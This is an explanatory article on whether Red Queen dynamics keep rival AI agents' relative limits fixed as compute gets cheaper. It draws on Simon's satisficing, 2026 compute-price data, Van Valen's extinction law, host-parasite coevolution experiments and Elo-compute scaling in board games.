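# Red Queen dynamics when rival AI agents also get cheaper compute

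## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Red Queen dynamics are processes in which each party has to keep improving just to hold its position against others that are also improving. Leigh Van Valen brought the phrase into evolutionary biology for a hypothesis about extinction, and people now apply it to arms races, business competition and programs that play against each other. Here it is applied to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal with little human supervision. As computation gets cheaper, an agent can search further before it acts. The argument is that if its rivals can do the same, the agent is no better placed than it was, and still has to settle for a good-enough option wherever it had to before. AI safety researchers are interested in this because an agent that pushes for the highest score it can get seems harder to keep within limits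 than one that stops at good enough.

Suppose rival firms run two trading agents, A and B, on the same exchange. Each firm spends $1,000 a day on computation, which pays for examining 1,000 possible trades, far fewer than the exchange offers. Then the supplier that both firms use halves its price, so each agent can examine 2,000 trades a day for the same money. Some of what A works out, such as the interest due on a bond, doesn't depend on B, and there the extra search simply helps. Much of the rest does depend on B, such as which mispriced orders B will take first and what B will do next. That part of A's problem gets harder because B can also search more.

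In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice runs as fast as she can beside the Red Queen, finds that she has not moved, and objects that in her own country running gets you somewhere. The Queen replies that in this country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

### Maximizers and satisficers

In AI, "compute" means the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Every real agent has a finite amount of compute and is bounded in that sense.

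The standard account of how a bounded agent chooses goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), written for the RAND Corporation, set out to describe rational choice by organisms with limited ability to compute. The version he published two years later opens with the "economic man" of textbook theory, whom he wanted to replace. Economists assumed this man had wide knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and "a skill in computation" that let him work out which of his options ranked highest on his scale of preference. Simon doubted that people making choices in real firms were much like this.

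Simon's alternative needs far less calculation. The agent has an aspiration level, which Simon, quoted by Competition Policy International, defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory". It takes the first option it finds that meets this level. Simon called this satisficing, and an agent that does it is a satisficer. A maximizer keeps searching as long as further search is worthwhile and picks the best option it can find.

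Why should cheaper compute turn the one into the other? Suppose an agent looks at options one at a time. Each is worth something between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and each look costs *c*. If the agent already holds an option worth *r*, another look improves on it by (1 − *r*)²/2 on average. Looking further pays only while that gain exceeds *c*, so the sensible aspiration level is

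*r* = 1 − √(2*c*).

If each look costs 0.02, the agent should accept the first option worth at least 0.80, its aspiration level, which takes five looks on average. Halving the cost raises the aspiration level to about 0.86 and the average number of looks to seven. At a hundredth of the original cost, the level is 0.98 and the average is fifty looks. As the cost approaches zero, the aspiration level approaches 1, the value of the best possible option, and the satisficer effectively becomes a maximizer.

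An agent that sets its aspiration level by that formula is already maximizing, if the cost of looking is counted. Some economists have therefore dismissed satisficing as ordinary optimization with a search cost added. Their argument works for agents that stop because looking is expensive, but it fails for an agent whose designers fixed its aspiration level at 0.80. That agent still stops at 0.80 however cheap looking becomes, and its owner keeps the savings. The expectation that cheap compute produces maximizers and the Red Queen reply to it both concern agents that stop because of the cost.

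### What compute has been costing

Language model providers charge by the token, the fragment of text in which a model reads and writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle one.

Those figures are prices per token, and models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the price of whole benchmark runs. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Frontier models are bigger and generate more tokens per problem. So a firm that always wants the best model may see its bill rise even as any fixed level of performance gets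 much cheaper.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI bases its estimates on purchase prices and the peak speeds listed on specification sheets, and its series ends in 2025, the year before the trend faltered.

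In 2026 demand for AI chips outran supply, and rents rose. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive and finance chief, told investors on 17 November that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, a generation several years old, at up to twice the original price. According to the same call, covered in 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), rents for the much newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. 星島日報's newspaper report *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) gives a rise of nearly 60% in a year for the H100, the best-known Hopper chip. Because a chip's speed doesn't depend on its rent, anyone who kept renting the same hardware through 2026 paid more for each operation.

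Then, in November, contract rental prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays a report that rents on certain multi-year contracts dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, and that SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12.

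Accounts of the cause differ. SemiAnalysis pointed to a surge in new supply while demand was still strong. American export rules added to that supply by putting about 300 megawatts of computing, previously rented to foreign customers, back on the market. The report that 财联社 relays also cites the export rules, but adds that more expensive financing and construction delays had reduced demand. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents such machines and rents them out, said that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast networking had become cheaper, and that rents for large, tightly connected clusters were still rising steeply. If Musk is right, prices were falling for a small trading firm while rising for a frontier laboratory.

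The shortage interrupted the fall in prices for people who rent chips, but not for people who buy tokens. Kress said token prices had dropped nearly 60% since May, which is more than a halving in about six months and faster than the long-run pace Du measured. She also linked the two trends, saying that cheaper tokens increase use so much that demand for chips rises. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is plausible given that weekly token traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter had reached 35 times its level of a year before. Firms like the two in the example would probably buy a model's output rather than run the chips themselves, so for them the halved bill is a fair picture of 2026.

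### Absolute capability and relative bound

When the price of compute halves for everyone, we can say both that agent A has improved and that it has not, depending on whether we mean its absolute capability or its relative bound. Absolute capability is what an agent can do, measured against a fixed standard. A relative bound is an agent's limit measured against the capacity of its rivals, where capacity means the amount of searching and calculating an agent can afford.

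Now suppose B's owner is richer than A's and pays for twice as many looks. Suppose also that the exchange contains a kind of bargain that is unrelated to B and takes 1,500 looks to find.

| | Looks A can afford | Looks B can afford | Can A find the 1,500-look bargain? | A's capacity ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 1,000 | 2,000 | No | 0.5 |
| Price halves for both | 2,000 | 4,000 | Yes | 0.5 |
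| Price halves for A alone | 2,000 | 2,000 | Yes | 1.0 |

The general price cut lets A reach a bargain it could never reach before, so its absolute capability has gone up, but its relative bound has not changed. If an agent's chance of winning a contested trade is its share of the pair's total looks, A wins one contested trade in three both before and after the cut. That rate would change only if A got a discount that B did not.

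### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the Red Queen argument runs as follows.

1. Whether an agent must settle for good enough depends on its capacity relative to the difficulty it faces.
2. Much of that difficulty comes from other optimizers.
3. Their capacity rises at the same rate.
4. Outcomes depend only on the ratio of capacities, so relative bounds stay fixed.
5. An agent with a fixed relative bound stays as far from maximizing as before.

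An optimizer here is anything that searches for options to serve its own ends, whether a program, a firm or a person.

Let *k* be the agent's capacity, *R* the capacity of its rivals, and *d* the difficulty that comes from everything else, such as the weather or the arithmetic of bonds. If the difficulty from rivals and the difficulty from everything else add together, premise 1 is about the fraction *k*/(*d* + *R*). Premise 3 multiplies both *k* and *R* by the same growth factor *g*, which gives *gk*/(*d* + *gR*). Premise 2 makes *d* small, and premise 4 treats it as zero, so *g* cancels and leaves the ratio *k*/*R*. If *d* is above zero, the fraction rises as compute gets cheaper but stays below *k*/*R*. For A in the table, with *d* at 500, the fraction starts at 0.40, reaches 0.44 when the price of compute halves for everyone, and can never exceed 0.50.

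Premise 5 affects the aspiration level. In the search example, halving the cost of a look from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the agent's aspiration level from 0.80 to 0.86. If B's extra searching removes half the options before A gets to them, A needs two looks for every option that is still open. Inspecting an open option then costs 0.02, as it did before the cut, so A looks twice as often but its aspiration level returns to 0.80.

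No single work appears to state all five premises. The argument as numbered here joins pieces from several writers who had other purposes.

Premise 1 is in the spirit of Simon, who explained satisficing by the gap between what a choice demands and what the chooser can compute. Its current form in AI research is the big world hypothesis of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (training agents by reward). The hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the world it acts in. In a notice of an early talk by Javed, the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023) concludes that such an agent cannot even represent the best policy, let alone find it.

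Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the plainest statement of premise 2. In *Import AI 440*, he expects "millions of AI agents" to compete in fields from cybersecurity to economics, each optimizing itself to meet some competitive test. He was discussing an experiment by the Japanese company Sakana, in which a language model wrote small programs that competed for a computer's memory. Clark took the result as a preview of the wider world and predicted that this kind of competitive pressure would itself improve AI systems. He does not say that the agents' limits will stay fixed.

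Javed and Sutton come closest to combining premises 1, 2 and 3. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises them as holding that the world becomes more complex as compute becomes more plentiful, for two reasons. More compute lets people sense the world in finer detail. It also lets them deploy more complex agents, which any other agent modelling the world must then model too. The second reason describes a Red Queen dynamic. However, Javed and Sutton say that the world's complexity rises alongside compute, whereas premise 3 requires it to rise at the same rate.

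Premise 4 most closely resembles assumptions in the mathematics of contests, where a player's chance of winning often depends only on relative strength. Neither Clark nor the summary of Javed and Sutton contains this premise.

*The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper on continual learning (the study of agents that never stop training), makes a claim close to premise 5. Earlier researchers limited the agent by hand, for instance by capping its size. The paper argues that such a cap is arbitrary and may reduce the benefits of scaling the agent up. It instead describes a setting in which the agent is part of its own environment and is therefore constrained whatever its capacity. Under such limits, an agent does best to keep adapting, using its capacity where it is most useful at the moment, and it never reaches a final solution. This constraint comes from being inside a larger world, so it would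 hold even for an agent with no rivals.

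## The origin of the idea in evolutionary biology

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know whether a group of organisms becomes more or less likely to go extinct the longer it has existed. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, he expected the risk of extinction to rise with age. He found that age made no difference, and in 1973 he published the result in a journal he had founded.

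### A constant chance of extinction

Van Valen collected the lifespans of many kinds of fossil organism, from single-celled plankton to ammonites and mammals. For each kind he counted how many species, genera or families had lasted to a given age, and plotted the logarithm of that number against the age. If the chance of dying out per million years is always μ, then out of *N*₀ groups the number left after *t* million years is

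*N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(−μ*t*),

and the logarithm falls in a straight line. With μ at 0.1, half the groups are gone after about seven million years, and a species that has already lasted twenty million years has the same prospects as a new one. If old species were safer, the line would flatten with age. If they wore out, it would steepen.

Most of Van Valen's lines were straight. He later wrote in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that this held for all, or almost all, ecologically similar groups with available data, and that each kind of organism has its own extinction rate. Early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones.

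This was puzzling because natural selection fits a lineage to its surroundings, so an old lineage ought to be better adapted than a young one and less likely to go extinct. Van Valen concluded that something cancels the gain. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) quotes his law that the effective environment of any homogeneous group "deteriorates at a stochastic constant rate". He argued that other species are enough to cause this. Species that live in similar ways draw on the same limited resources, so when one gets better at obtaining them, the others have less. Then the others adapt, and the first loses its advantage. If gains and losses cancel on average, every species keeps evolving and none becomes safer from extinction, even in a climate that never changes.

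According to Kitchell and Hoffman, the Red Queen hypothesis assumes a zero-sum game, in which any gain by one species is a loss that the others must bear or make up for by evolving. In *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, Van Valen treated energy as what species gain and lose, and measured fitness by the energy available for expansion instead of by the number of offspring.

His hypothesis contains the biological counterparts of premises 3 and 4, that rivals improve at the same rate and that only relative position matters. It allows absolute progress, since a lineage could become faster or better armoured over millions of years and still face the same chance of extinction.

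But a constant extinction rate is weak evidence that rivals cause extinction. Radioactive atoms also decay at a constant rate whatever their age, and they have no rivals. Droughts and cold spells that struck old and young lineages alike would produce the same straight lines.

### How the finding has held up

The law holds in some groups and periods and fails in others. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports no effect of species age on extinction risk over the Late Cretaceous as a whole. But in the last ten million years of that period, when dinosaurs were already in decline, old species died out faster than new ones. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports a similar contrast in fossil insects. Age had no detectable effect in two stable periods, but older lineages were much more likely to disappear during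 the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. The estimates for the stable periods are imprecise. On a scale where 1 means no effect and higher numbers mean risk rises with age, the 95% interval for the earlier period runs from 0.6 to 4.7.

In marine animals, by contrast, old genera usually survive better than young ones. Part of the difference comes from how many species each genus contains. Raup, a palaeontologist who worked on the same curves in the 1970s, pointed out that if species die out at a constant rate, the larger groups they belong to should not. A new genus typically has one species and vanishes with it, while an old genus has often accumulated several. But old genera still have an advantage after researchers allow for the number of species and the area they occupy.

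Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*. In their model, every genus starts with a fixed toughness. At each boundary between geological intervals, the model removes as many genera as the fossil record shows dying out, choosing those with the lowest toughness after adding a random amount for luck. Weak genera die out early, so the old survivors are mostly tough. The model has one adjustable number, the size of the luck, and its survival rates correlate at 0.95 with the real ones across 84 boundaries. Letting toughness change with age barely improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero.

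Van Valen's straight survivorship line doesn't fit marine genera, but the idea that lineages gain no lasting protection from extinction as they age holds up fairly well. However, their resistance to extinction could also stay constant if no lineage were adapting to keep up with its rivals.

Another model assumes no differences between species. Saulsbury and colleagues reproduced the high extinction rate of young species among graptoloids, an extinct group of plankton, by assuming that all species share one niche and that their population sizes drift at random. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replied that a good fit does not establish the model, and argued that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with high extinction among young species because new species often occupy small areas. If that is right, the hypothesis could be true even though the law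 that suggested it is false, but it would lose its original evidence.

### Physical change as the cause

The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky called the main rival view the Court Jester, after the medieval fool whose behaviour nobody could predict. On this view, species evolve, split and die out mostly in response to changes in the physical world, such as climate shifts, movements of the Earth's crust or asteroid impacts.

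Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, cites work on land mammals of the past 66 million years that strongly favours rivals over climate, and other studies that find a mixture of causes. One proposed way to reconcile these findings is that rivals dominate over short periods, while climate and geology dominate over long periods and large regions.

Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, want to retire the metaphor. They agree that most challenges organisms face come from other organisms, which is close to premise 2. But they argue that a new predator or competitor rarely wipes out its victims except on islands and in lakes, because elsewhere some victims find refuge. They also reject the assumption that resources are fixed. Phosphate, a nutrient that limits growth in the sea, became nearly seven times as concentrated over the past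 half-billion years. Plants released minerals from rock, and burrowing animals brought up buried nutrients. When resources grow like this, two competitors can both do better.

Their third objection is that most species hardly change most of the time. Adaptations only have to be adequate. Mussels grow faster and larger below the low-tide line, but live mainly between the tides, where fewer predators reach the adults. Predators therefore keep the species well below what it could achieve, though this is not satisficing in Simon's sense, because mussels do not choose to accept less.

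### Escalation, fluctuation and stasis

Coevolution, in which species evolve in response to each other, can go three ways. In escalation, both sides grow stronger, as when prey evolve thicker shells and predators evolve stronger claws. In fluctuation, types take turns being common. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage until one of them becomes common and parasites adapt to it too. In stasis, neither side changes much. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) adds a fourth pattern, the chase, in which the victim keeps evolving new traits and the attacker keeps adapting to them.

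Biologists can tell these apart by storing hosts and parasites from different dates and testing them against each other.

| Outcome | How a parasite does against hosts from different dates | Does absolute resistance rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Best against past hosts, worst against future ones | Yes |
| Fluctuation | Often best against current or recent hosts, with no lasting trend | No lasting rise |
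| Stasis | Much the same against all of them | No |

In 1984 Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith asked under what conditions coevolution would continue if the physical environment stayed the same. They used the lag load, a measure of how far a species falls short of the best form it could reach in its present surroundings. A species evolves faster the further behind it is, and it falls further behind when other species make progress.

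A stripped-down version of the idea shows what the answer depends on. Suppose all species have the same lag *L* and close it at a rate *aL*, while each unit of progress by the others sets a species back by *c* units. The lag then changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = (*c* − 1)*aL*.

If *c* is below 1, the lag shrinks and evolution stops. If *c* is above 1, the lag grows until some species fall too far behind to survive. Evolution continues at a steady pace only when *c* is exactly 1, so that rivals' gains cancel a species' own, as Van Valen's zero-sum assumption requires. Stenseth and Maynard Smith's full model also tracks the number of species, and Solé reports that it can keep changing without being driven by the physical environment.

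Michael Rosenzweig and colleagues revised the model in 1987. In their version, a species faces trade-offs, so its best form is a compromise that it can reach. It then stays there until something outside disturbs the system.

Vermeij and Roopnarine tried to count how often endless change should occur. In their game, each of three species pushes a trait of each of the other two either up or down. That makes six pushes and 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. All three species keep changing in one direction in only three of the 64. In eight more, the species that moved first stands still while the others keep changing, and in the remaining 53 every species ends up wavering or standing still. Vermeij and Roopnarine treat every push as equally strong and give all 64 patterns equal weight, so their count is a poor guide to how often each pattern occurs in nature. Still, it undercuts the idea that rivalry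 alone guarantees perpetual improvement.

### Running for life and running for dinner

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote the classic account of evolutionary arms races in 1979. Many of these races are asymmetric, in that one side evolves means of attack and the other means of defence. The stakes can be unequal too. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies and leaves no more offspring, whereas a fox that loses has only missed its dinner and may still breed. Selection for speed is therefore stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should tend to stay ahead. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

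Brockhurst and colleagues infer that Red Queen dynamics are less likely where selection is stronger on one side than the other, as it is between many predators and their prey. Selection is usually more even between parasites and hosts, and between predators and prey that can hurt them, such as garter snakes and the poisonous newts they eat. Even a balanced arms race can end, either because one side dies out or because further escalation no longer benefits either side.

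### Bacteria, viruses and water fleas

Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) come closest to a biological test of cheaper compute in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a virus that infects it, in six populations with plenty of nutrients and six with a tenth as much. Every two days, they moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, for a total of twelve transfers. They sampled 20 bacteria and 20 viruses from each population on each of six dates, then tested every virus against every bacterium from the same population, for 14,400 pairings per population.

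In five of the six rich populations, viruses infected bacteria from their past more easily than bacteria from their future, which is the sign of escalation. Both bacterial resistance and viral infectivity had risen in absolute terms. Only two of the six poor populations showed this trend. In three of the others, resistance and infectivity fluctuated without a trend.

Their mathematical model suggests two reasons. Resistance slows a bacterium's growth, which is a greater disadvantage when food is short. Poor medium also supports fewer bacteria and viruses, so the two meet less often and resistance is less useful.

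Even with ample food, escalation eventually stopped in a longer experiment with the same bacterium and virus, which Brockhurst and colleagues describe. Resistance and infectivity rose at first and then levelled off, while different types went on replacing one another. Resistance reduces the bacterium's fitness in other ways, and these reductions had accumulated until further resistance brought no net benefit. In soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, the types of bacterium and virus fluctuated from the start.

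Water fleas and their parasites provide a record from outside the laboratory, because the fleas' dormant eggs and the spores of a bacterial parasite survive in pond and lake mud. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived both from dated layers and reported in 2007 that parasites tended to infect fleas from their own time better than fleas from earlier or later layers. *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution* (Ashby, Gupta and Buckling, 2014) cites this as an example of fluctuation rather than an arms race. Each side kept changing, but the fleas did not build up resistance that worked against parasites of every date.

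### From evolved to purchased capacity

A general price cut for compute resembles the move to a richer medium. Both sides can buy more compute, and the results with bacteria suggest that both will then grow stronger in absolute terms. Those results do not show that the two sides will stay evenly matched, since one can pull ahead while both grow stronger.

A bacterium grows more slowly as it accumulates resistance, which is what stopped escalation in the flask. The two trading agents face a weaker limit, because a firm pays for search with money and the price of a given amount of search has mostly fallen. A firm will still stop buying compute when another $1,000 of it earns less than $1,000. Even at the same prices, A's owner has reason to spend more than B's if losing the contested trades would bankrupt A's owner but only give B's owner a bad year.

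Biological trade-offs apply only partly to AI agents. A bacterium that resists more viruses usually grows more slowly, whereas an agent with twice the compute can both value bonds more accurately and predict its rival better. An agent with a fixed budget does face a trade-off, because the looks it uses to predict B are not available for valuing bonds. Training may also create a trade-off, since computer programs that evolve against each other can become specialised to their current opponents.

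Brockhurst and colleagues note that competing species tend to diverge, which weakens the competition between them. A could likewise escape the race by moving into bonds that B ignores. In the lag equation, *c* would then fall below 1, and B's progress would no longer cancel A's.

Generation time matters much less when capacity can be bought. A species has to wait for useful mutations to arise and spread, so the side that breeds faster can often respond sooner. When a supplier halves its price, both firms can double their agents' searching the same day. This makes premise 3 more plausible for agents than for species, because foxes and rabbits don't get their speed from a common supplier. But the first jump in capacity then comes from outside the contest, as a change of climate does. Red Queen dynamics in Van Valen's sense begin only when A's owner buys more because B's owner did.

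## Contests decided by the ratio of the players' compute

Premise 4 of the Red Queen argument is that outcomes depend only on the ratio of the rivals' capacities. The best evidence for this premise comes from games between computer programs. These games are easier to study than contests between rabbits and foxes, because researchers can measure both players' capacities on one scale, by counting the operations that go into each, and can have them play thousands of times.

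### From ratings to a power law

Chess organisations rate players by the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A's rating exceeds B's by *D* points, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Equal players score 50% each. A lead of 100 points is worth 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the same predictions in another form. Each player has a strength, which is a positive number, and A's expected score is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses an illustration from Toby Ord in which each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to its strength, and a single draw decides the game. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so a player with 400 more points holds ten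 times as many tickets.

Now suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, *m*. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, worked out what follows. A player with compute *C* has a rating of *m* log₁₀*C* plus a constant. Dividing by 400 and undoing the logarithm gives

strength = constant × *C*^α, where α = *m*/400.

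So strength is a power of compute. If A has compute *k* and its rival has *R*, the constant drops out, and A's expected score is

*E* = *k*^α / (*k*^α + *R*^α) = 1 / (1 + (*R*/*k*)^α).

When a price cut multiplies both *k* and *R* by *g*, the factor *g*^α cancels and the score doesn't change. This derives premise 4 from a relationship researchers can measure. The result holds for any slope, provided Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If Elo rises along a curve, a twofold lead is worth more at some levels of compute than at others.

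### Two hundred players of Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found a linear trend in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Because the board can be any size, Jones could vary the game's difficulty as well as the compute.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from the improved moves. It learns only from self-play, meaning games the program plays against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and played them against each other, 1,024 games per pair with each side taking black in half of them, for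 a total of about 700 million games. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so Jones set perfect play at zero using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. Each curve started flat at the level of random moves, climbed in a nearly straight line, and flattened again at perfect play. During the climb, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo, whatever the board size. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed to beat random play by four. The pattern was regular enough that Jones could predict the curves for larger boards from those for smaller ones.

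Jones sums up the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. This resembles a simpler game that Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If A draws 2,000 numbers and B draws 1,000, each of the 3,000 is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two thirds of the games. The trading example used the same rule, with A's chance of winning a contested trade equal to its share of the pair's total looks. Jones suggests that perhaps a Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player that picks the better strategy wins.

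Jones cautioned that the match should be considered a coincidence until someone had studied other games. The match isn't exact even in Hex. The toy game corresponds to α = 1, or 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, while Neumann and Gros estimate α at about 1.3 from Jones's data. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase, α is 1.25 and a player with twice the compute wins 70% of games.

These figures are for training compute. A player can also use compute during the game to search further before each move, and Jones found that the two kinds substitute for each other. Ten times as much training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about fifteen. A player with less training than its rival can therefore compensate by searching more.

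### Equal and unequal growth

Suppose A and B play Hex, each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo, and A has twice B's compute. A's strength is then 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times B's, and A wins 70% of the games. If the price of compute falls by 90% and both buy ten times as much, the ratio is still two, so A still wins 70%. Both players have gained 500 Elo, and each would beat its former self in 95% of games. A would beat a player left at B's old level, with a twentieth of A's compute, in 98% of games.

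The result is very different if one side's compute grows faster. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B start with equal compute, and that each year A's grows fourfold and B's threefold.

| Years | A's compute ÷ B's | A against a player left at the starting level | B against the same player | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 85% | 80% | 59% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97% | 94% | 67% |
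| 5 | 4.2 | 99.98% | 99.90% | 86% |
| 10 | 17.8 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 97% |

A and B eventually get indistinguishable results against the old player, but after ten years B has almost no chance against A, even though B's compute has grown 59,000-fold. A Red Queen race stays level only if premise 3 also holds, and even a modest difference in growth rates lets one player pull ahead.

### Steeper and flatter lines

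Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to line up tokens. They trained AlphaZero players of many sizes, six times each with different random seeds, and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but α was only 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. They could not explain why Elo rose so much faster with compute in Hex. They suggest the reason may be that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, whereas their own networks varied only in width.

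Ratings from a closed pool of players could mislead if all the players share the same habits. So Neumann and Gros built a second set of Connect Four opponents from a solver, a program that calculates the best move exactly, and made them choose worse moves to varying degrees. Ratings based only on games against these opponents rose with network size at almost the same rate as before.

A third game, Oware, in which players move seeds around a row of pits, gave an α of 0.37, but its largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers. The reversal began before the players reached perfect play. Games of Oware and checkers tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions often recur in training. The larger networks learned these positions better but learned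 the more important early ones worse. In such a game, a player that uses its cheaper compute for a bigger network may fall behind one that doesn't.

Historical data on chess and Go programs suggest similar slopes. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019, over which time the programs' computing power grew by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. These are correlations across programs by different people, and the later programs also had better software. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. In the formula, better software multiplies a player's strength by a constant, so a general cut in the price of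 compute doesn't change that advantage either.

The newest results come from Google DeepMind and use single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. To create a contest, they had two agents play the same level separately and counted the higher score as the win. Elo rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. The scores themselves did not follow such a regular trend, so relative performance was easier to predict than absolute performance.

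| Game | Source | Elo per tenfold compute | α | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Oware | Neumann and Gros | 148 | 0.37 | 56% |
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go | Thompson and colleagues | 246 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
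| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |

Outside Hex, a player with twice the compute wins about 60% of the time, so the random-number game overstates the advantage. This doesn't affect premise 4, which needs only a constant slope, but the slope may not be constant. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated their fitted lines to a hundred times the compute used to fit them, the agents fell about 80 Elo short of the prediction in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added roughly 120 points, about half of what the line predicts. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers all environments.

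A chess program shows the bend more clearly. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43.20. Braun then varied how many continuations the program searched before each move, and rated each version by playing it against Stockfish 13, an older release of a leading chess engine.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
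|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Suppose A always searches ten times as much as B. With A at 1,000 searches and B at 100, A's predicted score based on the ratings is 94%. If both search a hundred times more, A's predicted score falls to 69% and B's rises from 6% to 31%, although the ratio of their compute is unchanged. The exact figures are uncertain because the versions did not play each other and because Braun ran up to 16 searches in parallel at the larger budgets, which can weaken play. Braun also varied only the search and kept the same network, while Jones trained a new network for each level of compute. Still, the trend counts against premise 4, because when each tenfold increase in search adds less strength than the last, a general price cut helps whichever player is behind.

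### The ceiling of perfect play

In a small enough game, more compute stops helping once a player is perfect. Training a player to near-perfect Hex on the 9×9 board took Jones a little under three hours on one graphics card. Each side of a zero-sum game can guarantee itself a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, and a perfect player already gets at least that against any opponent. Jones's players met in pairs of games, each playing black once, so two perfect players would each win half their games, even if one had a thousand times the other's compute.

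Neumann and Gros checked that their curve flattened because of this ceiling and not because training failed. In Connect Four, the curve stayed straight until the players came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver.

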